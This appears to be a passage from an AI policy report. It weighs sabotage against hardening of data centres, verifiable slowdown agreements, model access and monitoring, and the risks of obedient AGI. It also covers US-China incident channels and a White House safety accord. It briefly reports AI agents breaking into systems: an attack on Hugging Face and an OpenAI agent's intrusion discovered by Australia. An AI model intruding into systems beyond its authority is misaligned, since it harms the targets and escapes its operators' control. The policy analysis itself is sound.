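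Mazarr's alternative to sabotage is similar. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its whole society more resilient. It would scatter, hide and harden its data centres, strengthen its cybersecurity, and prepare essential services to keep working during a disruption.

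This conflicts with the sabotage proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, and suggest formal understandings against fortifying them, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. A government has to choose whether to make its AI projects easy or hard to stop.

The choice also affects the risk of losing control of AI. Data centres that can survive a foreign attack may also be harder for outsiders to shut down if the owner loses control of an AI. Better cybersecurity and backups would limit the harm that weaker misaligned AIs could do, but neither plan slows the development of stronger ones.

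The main weakness of Mazarr's plan is its assumption that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. An intelligence explosion might leave no time to build the defences. Mazarr answers that even brilliant AI would need years to turn many of its discoveries into real advantages, because people would have to test them and manufacture the products. Amodei reports that AI is speeding up its own development, which is some evidence against gradual progress in AI but much weaker evidence that factories or armies will change as fast.

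### Agreeing to slow down

An international agreement to slow AI progress could reduce both dangers. Slower progress would give alignment researchers more time and make shifts in power gradual enough for governments to bargain over them. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies called on the US government to help build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which counted more than 1,300 signatures on the call, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. Lifland and colleagues would start with American law and extend it abroad later.

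Checking compliance is the hardest part. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want the abilities that an agreement would ban, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and so would continue its own work. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak adds that inspectors may struggle to tell research that makes AI safer from research that makes it stronger. A developer might also disguise the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an old one.

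Verification wouldn't have to be perfect, though. In the earlier example where racing does little harm, a country gets 60 if both countries hold back and 70 if it alone accelerates. If the other country finds out and accelerates too, each gets 50. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one half. But if undetected cheating brought a decisive advantage worth 200, inspectors would need a more than 93 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. Agreements are therefore harder to enforce when cheating offers a larger advantage, which is also when countries most need them.

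Barak raises other problems. Countries might race to get as close as possible to whatever limit they had agreed on. Companies that could sell models but not train new ones might compete even harder for customers. A pause might also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. He still wants research on verification, and counts a verified pause among the options governments should consider.

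The terms of a deal matter more for preventing war than for preventing loss of control. Someone worried mainly about rogue AI might accept any agreement that slowed everyone down, even one that preserved the American lead. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal. That threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep them weak.

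### Who should have access to strong models

Barak describes a trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Governments can reduce misuse and accidents by restricting the strongest models to a few trusted users, keeping research secret and limiting models that anyone can download. But those users would then have more power over everyone else. Wider access would spread that power but also give more people the means to do harm.

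This trade-off divides people who fear rogue AI from people who fear conflict over shifting power, and it also divides the second group. In that second group, people who worry about terrorists want fewer people to have powerful models, while those who worry about a coup want courts, journalists and opposition parties to have them too.

Barak leans towards distribution. He suggests that companies monitor how people use their models, as well as programming the models to refuse. A North Korean intelligence officer has little reason not to try misusing a model if the only risk is a refusal, but may be deterred if the attempt could expose the whole plan. AI monitors could read private conversations under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access to the data. This protects privacy only if the company or government running the monitors follows those rules.

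Secrecy isn't necessarily safer either. Barak argues that running the next model's training and working for the armed forces are among the riskiest uses of AI, and that failures inside a closed organisation are easier to miss. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a ban on public access would not have prevented it. Barak has an interest in this conclusion because his employer sells access to its models, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

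### AI that does what its operators want

Alignment research is meant to keep AGI from taking over, but it may also help AGI's operators seize power. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a dictator can't use AGI to seize power unless it reliably does what the dictator wants.

They regard this as a trade-off that depends on the circumstances, not an inescapable dilemma. Whether better alignment lowers the overall risk depends on whether obedient AGI is less dangerous than misaligned AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AGI is misaligned and 5 per cent if it obeys its operators. Raising the chance that alignment succeeds from 50 to 90 per cent then cuts the overall risk from 12.5 to 6.5 per cent. If obedient AGI carried a 30 per cent risk instead, the same progress would increase the overall risk from 25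 to 29 per cent.

| Risk if AGI is misaligned | Risk if AGI is obedient | Overall risk with a 50% chance of alignment | Overall risk with a 90% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 25% | 29% |

The value of alignment research depends partly on who will operate the AI and what limits they face. Laws, courts and divided control over the systems can lower the risk from obedient AGI, which makes success in alignment more valuable. Barak doubts that training AI to refuse illegal orders would be enough, and would rather give AI to the people who oversee the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a human inspector, and governments could let it see more secrets because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

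### Where governments stand in late 2026

The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its standards include protections against AI getting into systems without permission, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same occasion Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

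The accord mainly addresses accidents and loss of control inside companies. Amodei says it recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. It does little about the pace of development or China's fears.

The United States and China have taken modest steps to prevent misjudgement. Before their leaders met in Washington in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

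The US-China channel could help if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI waited weeks before telling Australia about its agent's intrusion. The channel would work better if companies had to report such incidents within days. The two countries' leaders also disagree about the danger. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

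### Measures that both views support

People who disagree about the main danger can still support many of the same measures. For example, channels for reporting incidents cost little, help governments respond to a runaway system, and make them less likely to mistake it for an attack.

Outside evaluators inside AI companies can also serve both purposes. They may notice misbehaviour that the company has missed, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But foreign governments would have to trust them, and China has little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies selected. Research on other ways of verifying an agreement is useful for the same reasons, and it doesn't commit anyone to signing one. IFP and Barak both support it, despite their different positions.

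Stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would help whether the attacker was a state, a terrorist or an AI system. Barak recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of new viruses and faster vaccine development, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. A reliable count would also help inspectors check an agreement between great powers.

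Barak ranks alignment research first because people need trustworthy AI even to oversee a government. People who see conflict over shifting power as the main danger have good reason to agree if the law also limits how rulers may use obedient AI. Barak wants legislatures to update those laws now and to give oversight bodies strong models of their own.

A thief might run a stolen model without its safeguards, so people worried about loss of control want models tightly protected from theft. But Katzke and Futerman warn that if China can't steal American models, it may conclude that only force can stop the United States from pulling ahead.
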